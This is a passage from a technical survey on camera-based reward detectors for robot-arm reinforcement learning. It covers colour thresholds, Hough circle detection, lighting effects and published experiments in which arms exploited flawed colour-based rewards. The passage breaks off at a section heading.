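Random false arrivals have a milder effect. If each step has a 1% chance of one, regardless of what the arm does, about a third of the episodes that should last 40 steps end too early. This works like a discount factor of 0.99, because later steps count only if the episode is still running. It can change how policies rank if their arrival times are spread differently, but the arm can't make a false success more likely by moving to a particular place. If the errors are independent, requiring three accepted frames in a row would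 cut the chance of a false arrival to about one in a million for any given three frames, but it would do almost nothing about the mug, which stays in view as long as the arm does.

### Tightening the threshold

The designer can require a larger red area before the detector registers an arrival. Suppose the mug fills at most 400 pixels in any view the arm can reach, and the circle fills at most 700. The relative distances below are based on the assumption that visible area is inversely proportional to the square of the distance.

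| Share of image required | Pixels | Distance at which the circle counts, relative to the 1.5% setting | Mug | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 72 | 1.7 | accepted | accepted from too far away |
| 1.5% | 216 | 1 | accepted | accepted |
| 3% | 432 | 0.7 | rejected | accepted only from closer |
| 6% | 864 | 0.5 | rejected | never accepted |

Only the 3% setting separates the circle from the mug, but it misses arrivals that the 1.5% setting would have counted. If the mug could fill 800 pixels, no setting would accept the circle and reject the mug.

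The colour limits involve the same trade-off. Lowering the highest accepted green value from 80 to 50 excludes a mug with the colour (190, 60, 55), but it also excludes a slightly pale patch of the target at (200, 60, 60). Learned detectors have an equivalent setting. In *VLAW*, by Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), a model classifies a video of a robot arm as a success if its probability for the answer "yes" exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the model more conservative.

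Robot experiments give some reason to prefer false negatives to false positives. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) flipped rewards at random while training an arm to reach points in space. The arm still learned when a very large share of its successes went unrewarded, but its performance fell sharply as false positives increased. A plausible explanation is that successes are rare. If the arm is at the goal on 2 of every 100 steps, a false positive rate of 5% adds an average of 4.9 false rewards to the 2 real ones, while a false negative rate of 50% removes 1 real reward. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that in simulated instruction-following tasks, false positives did more harm than leaving out the instruction reward entirely.

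The preference isn't universal. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a language model to write code using a checker that made random errors. The best average test score was 0.896 when the checker rejected half the correct programs and accepted 5% of the wrong ones, and 0.878 when it rejected 5% of the correct programs and accepted half the wrong ones. Each result comes from a single random seed, and the paper finds no general advantage for either kind of error. A model that already writes many correct programs finds real successes more easily than an untrained robot arm does, which may explain some of the difference between the two settings.

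Lin and colleagues rewarded the robot only when its camera image exactly matched a goal image. Under this rule, a view of the mug would earn nothing unless it was also the goal image. To get positive examples, they relabelled past attempts as if an image the robot had reached had been its goal. The strict reward delays the best policy's entry into the acceptable region around the goal by no more than the time needed to cross that region. If the robot could enter the region in 40 steps, and crossing it takes at most 5, the best policy under the strict reward enters it within 45. They trained a physical Sawyer arm this way, and it finished about as close to the goal as an arm rewarded from its true position, although they ran only two random seeds.

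### Checks before training

A simple first check is to run the detector without the target. The monitor shows plain white while the arm moves through every posture that training will allow, and the program records an image and a reward every 40 milliseconds, which gives 15,000 images in ten minutes. Since there is no circle, every red pixel is a false positive. Holding the arm still for a while helps to identify the kind of error. If the reward still varies, the cause is something other than the arm's movement, but if the reward changes with posture, the arm could learn to seek it. Finding false negatives requires a second pass with the circle at known positions.

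The average from such a test can be misleading. If the mug gives a reward of 4 in 1% of the images and everything else gives 0, the average false reward is only 0.04 per step, but a trained arm could get 4 per step. The highest-scoring images matter more, and a person should look at them with their masks. The program can then start from the arm positions in the best few images, try small movements in each direction, and keep those that raise the score. Training a policy for an hour or two with no target on the screen is a more thorough search. If the policy's return rises well above that of random movement, the policy has found something red.

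These searches are worth doing because a fixed set of test images doesn't change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi warn that tests on fixed outputs may understate how often a learner produces errors it can exploit, though they add that nobody has measured this directly during training.

During training, the experimenter also needs a measure of success that doesn't use the red mask. In the monitor task, the program that draws the circle can supply its position on the screen, and the joint sensors give the camera's position. Once someone has measured where the monitor stands, the program can calculate the distance between the camera and the circle. Egashira and colleagues similarly recorded the judgements of a correct checker alongside those of the faulty one that trained the model. The experimenter has to keep checking throughout training, because the true reward can rise with the measured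 reward and then suddenly collapse, as in cases Skalse and colleagues describe. For a bean bag on a table, a person can watch a sample of episodes. If 50 reported arrivals include no false ones, the overall share of false arrivals could still be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

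## A UR10e arm in an ordinary laboratory

Colin Bellinger and Laurence Lamarche-Cliche repeated the red-circle task in 2023 without controlling what else the camera could see. *Learning Visual Tracking and Reaching with Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes their setup, a UR10e (a larger relative of the UR5) with a camera on its wrist and a monitor 70 centimetres away showing a red circle on white. Daylight enters the room through north-facing windows. Each episode starts with the camera pointing away from the monitor, so the reward program has to process images of the laboratory before the target comes into view.

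The arm moves one joint per step, by about 1 degree, and an episode lasts at most 150 steps. The circle stays in the middle of the monitor, appears at a random position for each episode, or starts in the middle and drifts. The policy receives a single image and no joint angles.

### Voting for circles

The reward depends on the circle's radius and position, so the program has to find a circle instead of just counting red pixels. Bellinger and Lamarche-Cliche used the Hough transform, which finds circles by counting how many edge pixels fit each candidate circle. *Innovative Adaptive Imaged Based Visual Servoing Control* (2025) uses the same method to locate round markers for a robot arm.

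Suppose the radius is 20 pixels and there is an edge at (100, 80). The centre must lie on a ring of radius 20 around that point, so every position on the ring gets one vote. Edges at (60, 80) and (80, 100) produce two more rings. All three meet at (80, 80), which therefore has three votes. A complete circle of this size has an outline of about 126 pixels, so its centre stands out with roughly that many votes.

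The radius is normally unknown, and searching every combination of centre and radius is slow. Huamán explains in *Hough Circle Transform* that OpenCV's HoughCircles function first uses the edges to find likely centres, then picks the best radius for each. The user sets how many votes a centre needs. A lower setting can produce more false circles, according to OpenCV's *Hough Circle Transform*.

No single vote threshold suits this task well, because the target's radius in the image ranges from 10 to 40 pixels. At a radius of 10, the outline is only about 63 pixels long. A threshold of 50 votes would find that circle even with a few gaps, but it would also accept a curved edge that follows little more than a quarter of a circle of radius 30. When the camera views the target from 45 degrees to the side, the target looks like an ellipse 71% as wide as it is high, and the votes no longer meet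 at one point.

HoughCircles also works on a greyscale image, so it ignores colour. The usual conversion turns pure red into a grey of 76 out of 255, so a pure red disc looks the same as a dark grey one.

Bellinger and Lamarche-Cliche first tuned the function on unprocessed images and found that it missed the target and reported false circles. They blame the changing light, the cluttered background, and the changing angles and distances. The edge detector looks for sharp changes in brightness, so a shadow or reflection can add or hide edges. The room also contained round objects, which a circle detector is designed to find even when they aren't the target.

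### Removing the background

They fixed this by removing most of the room from the image before looking for circles. The program splits each image into its red, green and blue channels. In each channel, it keeps only the pixels close to the maximum value and sets the rest to zero. It then uses the green and blue results as masks to erase pixels from the red result, and runs HoughCircles on what remains.

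The report gives no exact cut-off. The table assumes 240 out of 255 for all three channels, and the pixel values are illustrative.

| Surface | Red, green, blue | Channels that pass | Final red image |
|---|---|---|---|
| White screen | 255, 255, 255 | all three | erased |
| Red circle | 250, 20, 20 | red | kept |
| Grey wall | 120, 120, 120 | none | absent |
| Bright yellow | 250, 245, 40 | red and green | erased |
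| Bright orange | 250, 150, 30 | red | kept |
| Red mug in moderate light | 200, 40, 50 | none | absent |
| White screen with a warm tint | 250, 235, 225 | red | kept |

The red channel alone can't separate the circle from the screen, because white pixels have red values as high as red ones. The green and blue masks do that. The high cut-off removes the grey wall and most other surfaces in the room, which are dimmer than the monitor. It also removes the mug, although the mug's colour, (200, 40, 50), is within the example limits given earlier. In direct sunlight, the mug's red value could rise above 240, and the mug would then pass.

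This filter is stricter about brightness than those example limits but much looser about colour. Green and blue only have to stay below 240, instead of at or below 80, so bright orange and pink also pass. As the last row shows, the whole white screen passes too if the camera gives it a slight warm tint. The circle then blends into the screen, and HoughCircles has no outline to find. A green limit of 80 would still reject the tinted screen.

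Checking both colour and shape works better than checking either alone. The colour filter discards most of the round objects in the room, and the circle test can reject an orange folder or a sunlit red jacket. But a red indicator lamp or a red disc on another screen could pass both tests.

### The goal test and the shaping formulas

The program registers the goal when the detected circle has a radius of more than 30 pixels and its centre is less than 70 pixels from the centre of the image. A circle of radius 30 covers 2.4% of the 400 by 300 pixel image, and the area where its centre may fall covers 13%. The position condition does little to exclude a red disc elsewhere in the room, because the arm can turn the camera until the disc is in the middle.

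Reaching the goal earns 20 points and ends the episode. A step with no target in view earns −0.01, and an attempted move beyond the safety limits costs 1 point. For every other step, the report prints these formulas, in which d is the distance between the circle's centre and the image's centre and ρ is the circle's radius, both in pixels:

distance reward = −d / 250

radius reward = (ρ − 40) / (40 − 10)

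reward = distance reward + radius reward

According to the accompanying text, these rewards lie between zero and one, but the formulas give values from −2 to 0. A circle of radius 20 in the exact centre gets a reward of −0.67. The best view that still fails the goal test, with a radius of 40 and a distance of 70, gets −0.28. With the formulas as printed, every view of the target that fails the goal test gets a lower reward than a view without the target.

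This would often make avoiding the target the better policy. An arm that looks away for all 150 steps scores −1.5. One that keeps the circle in view for 50 steps, at an average of −0.6 per step, and then reaches the goal scores −30 + 20, or −10. Yet the trained arms in the report found the monitor and kept the circle in view, so the formulas probably don't match the reward that the program used. Anyone repeating the experiment should check the reward in the published code first.

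The sign of the rewards also determines how a false circle affects the arm. If the rewards are positive, as stated in the text, a red disc on a shelf attracts the arm even when the disc is too small to pass the goal test. If they are negative, the arm avoids such a disc and benefits only from finding one that passes the test.

With positive rewards, an arm that finds the circle early could earn more by hovering just short of it than by collecting the 20 points for arriving, because the episode ends at the goal.

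### What the arm learned

Bellinger and Lamarche-Cliche compared two learning algorithms in three independent trials each. Deep Q-learning (DQN) estimates the future return of every possible action and reuses stored experience. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) directly adjusts the probabilities of the actions, in small updates based on recent experience. Each training run took about three and a half hours.

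After 40,000 training steps, PPO had a much higher average reward than DQN on all three versions of the task. With another 20,000 steps, DQN roughly caught up on the random and drifting targets but stayed far behind on the stationary one, where it learned to keep the circle in view but didn't reach the goal within 150 steps. PPO needed 110 steps on average and was still improving when training stopped. Bellinger and Lamarche-Cliche attribute DQN's slow learning to the way it explores and samples its stored experience. If the rewards were positive, the incentive to hover could also lead DQN to keep the circle in view without reaching the goal.

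For PPO, the randomly placed target was the hardest because the arm had to search for it in every episode. In the sample episodes, the stationary circle was large in the image after 20 seconds, while the randomly placed one was still small and sometimes off-centre after 35 seconds.

These results show that the repaired detector was good enough for learning, but not how accurate it was. Bellinger and Lamarche-Cliche write that the filter significantly reduced false positives but that the rewards remained noisy. They don't count the false or missed circles before or after the repair, or report a training run with the original detector. The average reward and the episode length both depend on the detector, so a false arrival would improve both. Pictures from a second camera, which recorded the arm and the monitor, are better evidence. They show the arm going to the real target in three episodes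 per task, but nine episodes are too few to estimate an error rate.

### When daylight changes the colours

Robot-soccer teams had been working on the same problem for years, because their robots recognised the ball, goals and carpet by colour. For RoboCup 2003, an international robot-soccer event, Mayer, Utz and Kraetzschmar measured how much those colours change with the light (*Playing Robot Soccer under Natural Light*). They outlined the objects by hand in images taken under three kinds of light, so the results don't depend on any colour threshold. The table gives the average hues in degrees around the colour circle.

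| Object | Fluorescent light, evening | Midday, tinted windows | Laboratory, daylight from one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green carpet | 151 | 194 | 174 |
| Blue goal | 211 | 218 | 208 |
| Yellow goal | 44 | 74 | 65 |
| Orange objects | 7 | 348 | 2 |

The hue tolerance of 10 quoted earlier for OpenCV corresponds to 20 degrees on this scale. A threshold centred on the evening values would miss the average carpet and yellow-goal pixels at midday. It would easily include the blue but barely include the orange, whose hue moved 19 degrees across the point where the scale wraps around.

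A hue threshold therefore still works when the light only becomes dimmer, but not when the light changes colour. Normalised colour, which divides each channel by the sum of all three, has the same limitation. Between two images taken within 14 minutes of each other, a cloud covered the sun and the carpet's average colour changed from (81, 190, 168) to (88, 149, 155). Green's share of the total fell from 43% to 38%, and the hue moved by about 17 degrees. With a fixed calibration, the program then failed to recognise much of the carpet.

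Mayer and colleagues found that colour thresholds wide enough for all the lighting conditions caused too many misclassifications under any one of them. At midday, the robots' cyan markers looked so much like the white wall that the team couldn't find a manual calibration that reliably separated the two.

A comparison on road signs suggests that normalised colour is at least as useful as HSV and simpler to compute. In *Goal Evaluation of Segmentation Algorithms for Traffic Sign Recognition*, Gómez-Moreno, Maldonado-Bascón and colleagues (2010) ran a complete recognition system on 313 images and changed only the method that separated signs from the background. They chose the images for problems such as rain, poor light and backgrounds of a similar colour. Normalised RGB did best overall, and hue and saturation brought no improvement. The best recognition rate was only 69% on these images and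 78% on a separate validation set, but ordinary road images should give higher rates.

Both methods are unreliable in dark areas. If sensor noise changes a nearly black pixel from (4, 4, 4) to (7, 4, 4), red's share rises from 33% to 47%, although the pixel still looks black. Programs therefore also need a minimum brightness.

### Camera settings and recalibration

Part of the variation comes from the camera. Automatic exposure changes the brightness of every pixel when something bright enters the picture, and automatic white balance changes the proportions of red, green and blue. Fixing both settings removes these changes but not those caused by the room's light. In *Towards automatic colour segmentation for robot soccer*, Bailey, Contreras and Sen Gupta (2015) instead adjusted gain and white balance automatically in the camera, which significantly reduced the effect of lighting on their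 thresholds.

Automatic colour correction on a wrist camera can affect the reward as the arm approaches its target. Some methods estimate the colour of the light from the average colour of the image. Sridharan and Stone (2009), in *Color Learning and Illumination Invariance on Mobile Robots*, note that these methods can't distinguish a change in the light from a change in the surfaces in view. As the arm approaches a red target, the average becomes redder and the program may turn red down. In an image that is 90% white and 10% pure red, making the three channel averages equal without changing overall brightness would lower the target's red value from 255 to 238. The assumed cut-off is 240, so the target would disappear from the mask. Correcting the colours against a fixed white patch avoids this problem.

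A robot can also relearn its colour thresholds when the light changes. Heinemann, Sehnke and colleagues developed an algorithm that does this during a soccer match. *Self-calibration of Colormetric Parameters in Vision Systems* describes software that lets soccer robots adjust their own camera settings.

Sridharan and Stone measured how much such adaptation helps. Their four-legged Aibo robots were given the position, size and colour name of certain objects on the field. A robot could learn its colour map in about 6 minutes by looking at these objects, whereas manual labelling took hours. It also stored colour statistics from its images and later used them to detect changes in the light.

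The robot had to find an object and walk to it, with 15 trials per condition. Under constant light, it took 6.2 seconds on average. When the light changed slowly, a robot that adapted only to large changes took 31.7 seconds and failed 9 times. When the light changed suddenly, a robot that adapted only to small changes took 45.1 seconds and failed 13 times. A robot with both kinds of adaptation took 6.2 seconds under slow changes and 9.7 seconds under sudden ones, with no failures.

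The lighting ranged from about 400 to 1,600 lux, a wide range for an indoor room. But the large changes were to conditions similar to ones the robots had already learned, so their perfect record doesn't show how they would cope with unfamiliar light. Sridharan and Stone still considered the general problem unsolved in 2009.

Recalibrating a reward detector changes the reward function. If the program recalibrates during training, the same view of the target may earn a larger reward in the afternoon than in the morning, and an algorithm such as DQN will learn from a mixture of the two reward functions. With a monitor, the program can check the calibration between episodes. It moves the arm to a fixed posture facing the screen, displays plain white and then plain red, and compares the camera values with earlier ones. Correcting the image to match the earlier values keeps the reward more consistent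 than adjusting the thresholds as the light changes.

### Size and shape tests

A false region with the right colour may still have the wrong shape. The software described in FIRST's *Color Locator (Round Blobs)*, written for a robotics competition, fits a circle to each coloured region and reports its circularity, radius and centre. A common formula for circularity is 4π times the area divided by the square of the perimeter. A circle scores 1 and a square 0.79, so a minimum of 0.85 would reject a red book or the side of a mug.

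The shape test would also reject the real target from some angles. A flat circle scores 0.96 at 45 degrees but 0.84 at 60 degrees. Glare or a passing cable can break up the outline and lower the score further. A stricter test therefore requires the arm to face the target more directly before it earns any reward.

The road-sign experiments support Bellinger and Lamarche-Cliche's choice to use colour first and shape second. Gómez-Moreno and colleagues applied a shape test after each method of separating signs from the background. When the method used only edges, the system produced too many false detections, and they concluded that edge detection could only supplement colour.

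An object's size in a camera image depends on its distance as well as its real size, so size is a weaker test than it seems. A red disc 5 centimetres wide and 35 centimetres away looks as large as one 10 centimetres wide and 70 centimetres away. The UR10e's range of 10 to 40 pixels excludes specks and very large shapes, but the arm can bring many other discs into that range by moving closer or farther away.

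Better colour processing can therefore recover a target lost in changing light and reject surfaces that only looked red because of the camera settings. Shape tests remove coloured objects with the wrong outline. Neither helps with a second red disc that looks like the target from some position the arm can reach, because these tests give the same answer for any two objects that produce the same pixels. Making the detector more tolerant of changes in light increases the number of such objects, since a dark red disc in sunlight and a bright red one in shade can produce the same colour in the image. To prefer the real target, the program needs information that the coloured patch doesn't contain, such as the target's position in the room.

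## Coloured blocks in a basket of the same colour

In *Simple Sensor Intentions for Exploration*, Hertweck, Riedmiller and colleagues (2020) trained a robot arm to lift a coloured block from a basket. In some simulated tests, they deliberately gave part of the basket the same colour as the block. This appears to be the most direct published test of a same-coloured background. The experiment uses colour to compute extra rewards that encourage the arm to interact with the block until it learns to lift it, not to decide whether the arm has succeeded.

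### Rewards for moving the average

A Sawyer arm with a two-finger gripper faces a basket 20 centimetres square, which holds a block 5 centimetres wide. Three fixed cameras at the corners of the basket provide images of 64 by 64 pixels. The main reward is sparse, with a value of 1 when the gripper's touch sensor is active and the gripper is more than 15 centimetres above the basket, and 0 otherwise. An untrained arm almost never earns it by chance, and in simulation an arm trained on this reward alone never learned to lift the block.

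Hertweck and colleagues therefore added auxiliary rewards for easier side tasks that lead the robot to useful experience. They used the Scheduled Auxiliary Control framework, which Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning by Playing*. Each reward has its own policy, and all the policies learn from one shared store of experience. A scheduler selects which policy controls the arm, and in the block experiments it selects three in turn during each episode. The 2018 side tasks included moving an object and bringing two objects together, so the program needed the objects' positions.

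The 2020 side tasks need only a colour threshold. The program makes a mask of the block's colour and computes the average horizontal position and the average vertical position of the mask's pixels. If z stands for either average, the two kinds of auxiliary reward are

target reward = 1 − |z − ẑ| / (z_max − z_min)

change reward = α · (z_now − z_before) / (z_max − z_min)

Here ẑ is the position that the average should reach, and z_max and z_min are the ends of its range. Hertweck and colleagues set ẑ to one end or the other. On a scale from 0 to 100, with ẑ at 100, an average of 70 earns 0.7 at every step it stays there. The change reward depends only on movement since the previous step. It rewards an increase when α = 1 and a decrease when α = −1, and movement in the wrong direction gives a negative reward. With α = 1, a shift from 70 to 72 earns 0.02 once, before it is multiplied by a constant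 that brings the two kinds of reward to a similar scale.

If an image has no pixels of the chosen colour, there is no average to compute, so the program gives a reward of zero if the episode has just begun and otherwise uses the last known value. The published description does not specify whether this is the last reward or the last average. If the program repeats the last reward, an arm that pushes the block the right way and then hides it keeps receiving the change reward. If it repeats the last average, the change reward is zero until the block reappears. In both cases, the target reward still depends on where the camera last saw the block.

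The printed formula for z also differs from the description in words, which defines z as the average position of the matching pixels. The formula adds up the positions of all image columns that contain at least one matching pixel, then divides by the image's width. This would make a matching background even more troublesome, because if the background already had a matching pixel in every column, moving the block sideways wouldn't change z. The calculations below use the average.

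The method worked with a plain background. The simulated experiments used 64 copies of the arm at once. The arms began to nudge the block after about 500 episodes on each copy, were lifting it deliberately after about 2,000, and had reached their final performance after about 4,000. A hand-designed dense reward for reaching and grasping taught the task faster, but on a real robot it would have required camera calibration and a program to estimate the block's position.

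### More of the same colour

Hertweck and colleagues first put two blocks of the same colour in the basket, and the arm still learned to lift. If the blocks look equally large, pushing one moves their average position half as far, so the arm is still rewarded for pushing either block. The second block can't make the main reward wrong either, because lifting either one counts as success.

In the next test, a fixed part of the basket had the block's colour, and the arm still learned to lift. But when Hertweck and colleagues increased the share of matching background, the arm at some point stopped learning to interact with the block. Instead, it moved the average by hiding coloured pixels behind its arm and gripper.

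They don't say how much of the background had to match to trigger the change, and they report no learning curves or success rates for these tests. In a shorter workshop version, Hertweck and colleagues say only that lifting still works if "(small)" parts of the background match, and they don't mention the hiding. The evidence shows that a learning arm can find this exploit, but it isn't enough to predict when one will.

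A simplified example shows why hiding becomes attractive. Suppose 900 background pixels are spread evenly over positions 0 to 100 and the block adds 100 pixels at position 50. The average position is then 50.

| What the arm does | New average | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the block 20 to the right | 52 | 2 |
| Pushes the block to the right edge | 55 | 5 |
| Covers the right half of the background, leaving the block in view | 29.5 | about 20, to the left |

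Without the background, pushing the block by 20 would shift the average by 20. The matching background pixels reduce this shift to 2. The arm can shift the average about four times as far as the best possible push by covering half of those pixels. Covering the left half moves the average to the right.

In this example, covering half the matching background beats pushing the block to the edge once about 256 background pixels match the block's colour, roughly two and a half times the number of pixels in the block. In a real basket, that number would depend on the camera angle, the shape of the matching area and how much of it the arm can cover.

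Hiding is also easier to discover. An untrained arm changes the average as soon as it drifts across the basket, but it has to touch the block to affect it. The background can therefore shape the arm's behaviour before the arm has pushed the block often enough to learn from doing so.

The cameras are fixed and the basket's false pixels are in the image from the start, whereas the mug had to come into view before the arm could exploit it. The arm controls the average by removing some of these pixels. An experimenter who checked the detector on an empty basket, with the arm out of the way, would therefore see a steady error and could easily assume it was harmless.

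### The penalty for moving the wrong way

Hertweck and colleagues found a second exploit when they rewarded movement in the right direction without penalising movement in the wrong one. The arm waved its gripper back and forth in front of the camera, hiding and revealing the block. This exploit doesn't require a matching background. As the gripper slides over a block from one side, the average position of the visible part shifts towards the other side by up to half the block's width, then moves back when the gripper withdraws. If the block is 20 units wide on the scale of 100, each wave can earn up to about 0.1 without a penalty.

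With the penalty, the change rewards over an episode add up to the final average minus the first one, divided by the range, regardless of what happened in between. Moving the average 20 to the right and then 20 back earns 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. The discount factor of 0.99 makes the later loss count slightly less than the earlier gain, but moving the average to the far side and leaving it there still earns more than moving it back and forth.

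The same principle appears in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which traced well-known "bugs" to extra rewards that don't come from a potential, a number attached to each state. A reward based on the change in potential adds up to zero when the robot returns to the state it started from. Ignoring the discount, the change reward has this form only when it includes the penalty, with the average colour position as the potential.

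The penalty has no effect if the arm covers half the basket and stays there. Covering it shifts the average position, and the arm keeps the reward for that shift.

### Two cameras and many colours

On the real robot, the program computed the auxiliary reward separately for each of two cameras at right angles and combined the results. The reward reached its maximum only if the average moved in the desired direction in both images. Hertweck and colleagues did this to make the signal more robust, but they don't report testing it with a matching basket.

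A second camera should help more against the arm hiding part of the basket than against a mug, because an arm that covers the right half of the basket in one view may cover a different part, or very little, in another. The benefit depends on how the program combines the rewards. If it averages them, covering the background in only one view still counts as a shift of about 10 in the example, compared with 2 for pushing the block by 20 in both. If it takes the smaller of the two, hiding pixels from a single camera adds no reward. The description mentions an "accumulated reward", which suggests a sum, so a large enough gain from hiding pixels in one view could still exceed the reward for pushing the block.

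Another variation added up the rewards for many colours, so the designer didn't have to know the block's colour in advance. The simulated arm learned to lift even though the block's colour changed in every episode. Once the real robot could lift one object, the researchers replaced that object with another of a different colour or shape. Performance dropped after each swap and then recovered. The objects included a soft, multicoloured baby toy.

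Each colour has its own average, so a large green area doesn't dilute the movement of a red block. But the arm can also earn reward by hiding the green area, and a longer list of colours makes it more likely that something in the background matches one of them. Summing over colours therefore removes the need to choose a colour, but it doesn't solve the problem of a matching background.

The main reward is based on the gripper's height, which the program calculates from the joint angles, and on whether the touch sensor registers that the gripper is holding something. Neither measurement uses colour, and covering the basket does not change them, so an arm that has only learned to hide pixels gets a main reward of zero.

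### Six days of lifting, three days of catching

For lifting on the real robot, Hertweck and colleagues used six auxiliary rewards. Four rewarded moving the average colour position left, right, up and down, and two rewarded switching the touch sensor on and off. The arm first pushed the block around, then learned to move it to the sides of the basket, where it got its first touch rewards. Soon afterwards it learned to grasp and lift the block. Lifting became reliable after about 9,000 episodes, or roughly six days.

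In simulation, each of 64 copies ran 4,000 episodes, for a total of 256,000, far more than the real arm needed. The simulated runs used more data to save time, whereas the real arm had a scheduler that learned which auxiliary policies led to lifting. The real arm also repeated each chosen action for up to 20 steps, which takes an exploring arm farther than a new random action at every step.

The same four colour rewards also helped with a very different task, ball-in-a-cup, in which the arm swings a ball on a 40-centimetre string and has to catch it in a cup attached to its wrist. A motion-capture system detects whether the ball is in the cup, and the main reward is 1 if it is. The colour rewards encouraged the arm to get the ball moving, and it learned to catch after about 4,000 episodes, or three days.

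The equipment for this task left little opportunity to hide the ball from the cameras. The cup has a woven net, so the cameras can see the ball even inside it, and joint limits keep the ball and cup in both images at all times. But in the basket, the arm has to work between the cameras and the block, so it will sometimes hide the block even when it behaves as intended.

### Why a flawed auxiliary reward does less harm

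If the UR5's only reward counts red pixels, an arm that settles on the mug finishes training with the wrong policy. An arm that learns to hide pixels in the basket has a bad auxiliary policy, but the lifting policy learns from the main reward alone. The lifting policy can still learn from steps where the arm covers the basket, because the program correctly labels them with a main reward of 0. The researchers can discard the auxiliary policies after training.

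Riedmiller and colleagues designed the framework with this separation in mind, to avoid the bias that a hand-written dense reward introduces. They also train their scheduler on the main reward only. If hiding pixels never leads to lifting but another auxiliary task does, a learned scheduler will come to choose the other task more often.

Compare this with a method that adds its extra reward to the main one. *CDE* (2025) computes

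total reward = task reward + weight × error

where the error, limited to between 0 and 1, measures how badly a neural network reconstructs the target's mask from what it has learned about the image. The error tends to be larger in unfamiliar situations, so the bonus encourages the robot to visit new states in which the target is present. But the same policy pursues both the bonus and the task. If some view kept the error high without bringing the robot closer to success, that policy could learn to seek the view, and the designer would have to keep the weight small enough for the task reward to win.

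Separate policies limit the damage from a useless auxiliary reward, but each auxiliary policy still takes up training time. In the simulated lifting task, the scheduler chose at random among four auxiliary policies and the main one, so each controlled the arm for about a fifth of the time. One useless auxiliary reward is tolerable under these conditions. The block usually lay at the bottom of the basket already, so the policy for moving the average downwards earned little reward, but the arm still learned to lift.

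When a large background matches the block's colour, all four colour rewards let every auxiliary policy earn more by hiding pixels than by pushing the block. The arm rarely touches the block except by accident, so the main policy has no successful lifts to learn from, just as when it is trained without any auxiliary rewards.

A learned scheduler can't correct the problem at this stage, because it has no successful lifts by which to compare the auxiliary policies. *Representation Matters* (Wulfmeier, Byravan and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up from the same research group, changed the scheduler for this early phase. The new scheduler favours auxiliary tasks that earn some reward but that the robot hasn't fully mastered, instead of choosing at random. This gives a strong learning signal when the rewards are sound, but the scheduler would also favour hiding pixels while the arm was still getting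 better at it.

The failure is easy to notice because the auxiliary returns rise while the main return stays at zero. The main return comes from sensors that hidden pixels can't affect.

### Filtering out the background

Hertweck and colleagues mention filtering the background out of the image, but they left this for future work. Wulfmeier and colleagues compared the colour averages with features that neural networks had learned from unlabelled images. One network divided the image into objects and background, and another found points on things that moved independently. In simulated lifting, stacking and pushing, auxiliary tasks based on either kind of feature helped the arm learn. Tasks based on the colour averages also worked when there were only a few of them. The comparison didn't include a background in the block's colour, so it doesn't show whether the learned features would have prevented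 the hiding.

In *ROLL*, Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) removed the background explicitly. They recorded 2,000 images of a simulated arm moving at random with no objects present and used them to build a model of the usual colours at each pixel. Anything that differs from this model counts as foreground. A neural network then identifies the arm's pixels and removes them too, which leaves only the objects. Another network compresses the remaining image and a goal image into short lists of numbers, and the reward is higher the closer the two lists are.

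ROLL would remove a fixed green patch on the basket from the image before computing the reward, so covering the patch would earn nothing. But its background model compares colours, so if a green block lies in front of a green part of the basket, the model may also remove most of the block's pixels as background. Shadows and differently lit sides might preserve some of them. Wang and colleagues didn't test such a case.

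They did deal with an arm that hides the object, by using a network with a memory that estimates the object's position from earlier images. They trained it by deleting parts of the object from some images and requiring the same position estimate as for the complete ones. With 85% of a puck's pixels missing, the average position error was about 1 centimetre, compared with 2.2 centimetres for the memory without this training and 3.1 centimetres without any memory. On a pushing task in which the arm often hid the puck, the policy learned very poorly without the memory and not at all when the reward used the whole image.

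In four of five simulated tasks, ROLL clearly outperformed an older method that compared whole images. In the fifth, opening a door, the two performed about equally. The older method often matched the arm's position to the goal image and ignored the puck. This closely resembles the hiding exploit, because the arm earned reward through its own appearance in the image.

*ALAN* (Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak, 2023) applied a similar idea to a real Franka arm in two toy kitchens. A network trained on 200 images masks out the robot, and the reward measures how much the rest of the scene has changed since the start of the episode. This reward requires no target colour, and a static background adds nothing to it, however large. The comparison must ignore any area the arm covers in either image, because otherwise hiding an object would count as a change.

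After 100 to 150 short attempts per task, the researchers gave the robot 10 trials per task to reproduce a goal photograph. With ALAN, it opened the cabinet in all 10 trials, the fridge in 7 and the top shelf in 8, and picked up a knife in 6. With an earlier exploration method, it opened the cabinet twice and failed every trial of the other tasks. Mendonca and colleagues explain that the arm fills much of the image, so the earlier method went mostly into learning to predict the arm. ALAN also rewarded the robot for seeking changes it couldn't yet predict, so masking accounts for only part of the improvement. With the simpler reward for change alone, the robot opened the cabinet in 7 trials, the fridge in 5 and the shelf in 9, but never picked up the knife.

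Another approach is to reward the arm for keeping the target visible. *Grasp Anything* (2024) estimates the fraction of an object's surface points that the camera can see and adds it to the reward with a weight of 20, compared with 50 for the sparse task reward. In the basket, this term would discourage the arm from covering the block but not from covering the matching background around it. It also requires the object's shape and position, which the colour averages were supposed to make unnecessary.

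The designer can also build the background to suit the detector. In *Real-World Fluid Directed Rigid Body Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bhardwaj, Romano and colleagues (2024) trained a program to move coloured table tennis balls with nine air jets inside a shallow box. The box has a black back panel and even lighting from an LED strip. For one task, the reward was the height of the orange ball in the image, with a purple and a green ball as distractors. After about a million steps, or roughly a day of data, the program learned to keep the orange ball near the top and push the others into a lower corner.

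This reward is similar to the average colour position in the basket experiment. Here it could serve as the main reward because the panel contains none of the balls' colours and there is no arm to cover anything. The jets can change the orange ball's position in the image only by moving the ball, except when another ball passes in front of it.

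## Videos playing behind the target: the MaDi experiments

The monitor in the UR5 task normally shows a red circle on a white background. In *MaDi*, Grooten and colleagues trained the arm with this display, then played videos behind the circle to test whether the arm could still find its target. The videos changed the images the policy received, but the researchers took care to keep them from affecting the reward. The experiment therefore provides a lot of evidence about policies that ignore a distracting background, but very little about rewards that ignore one.

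### A network that dims pixels

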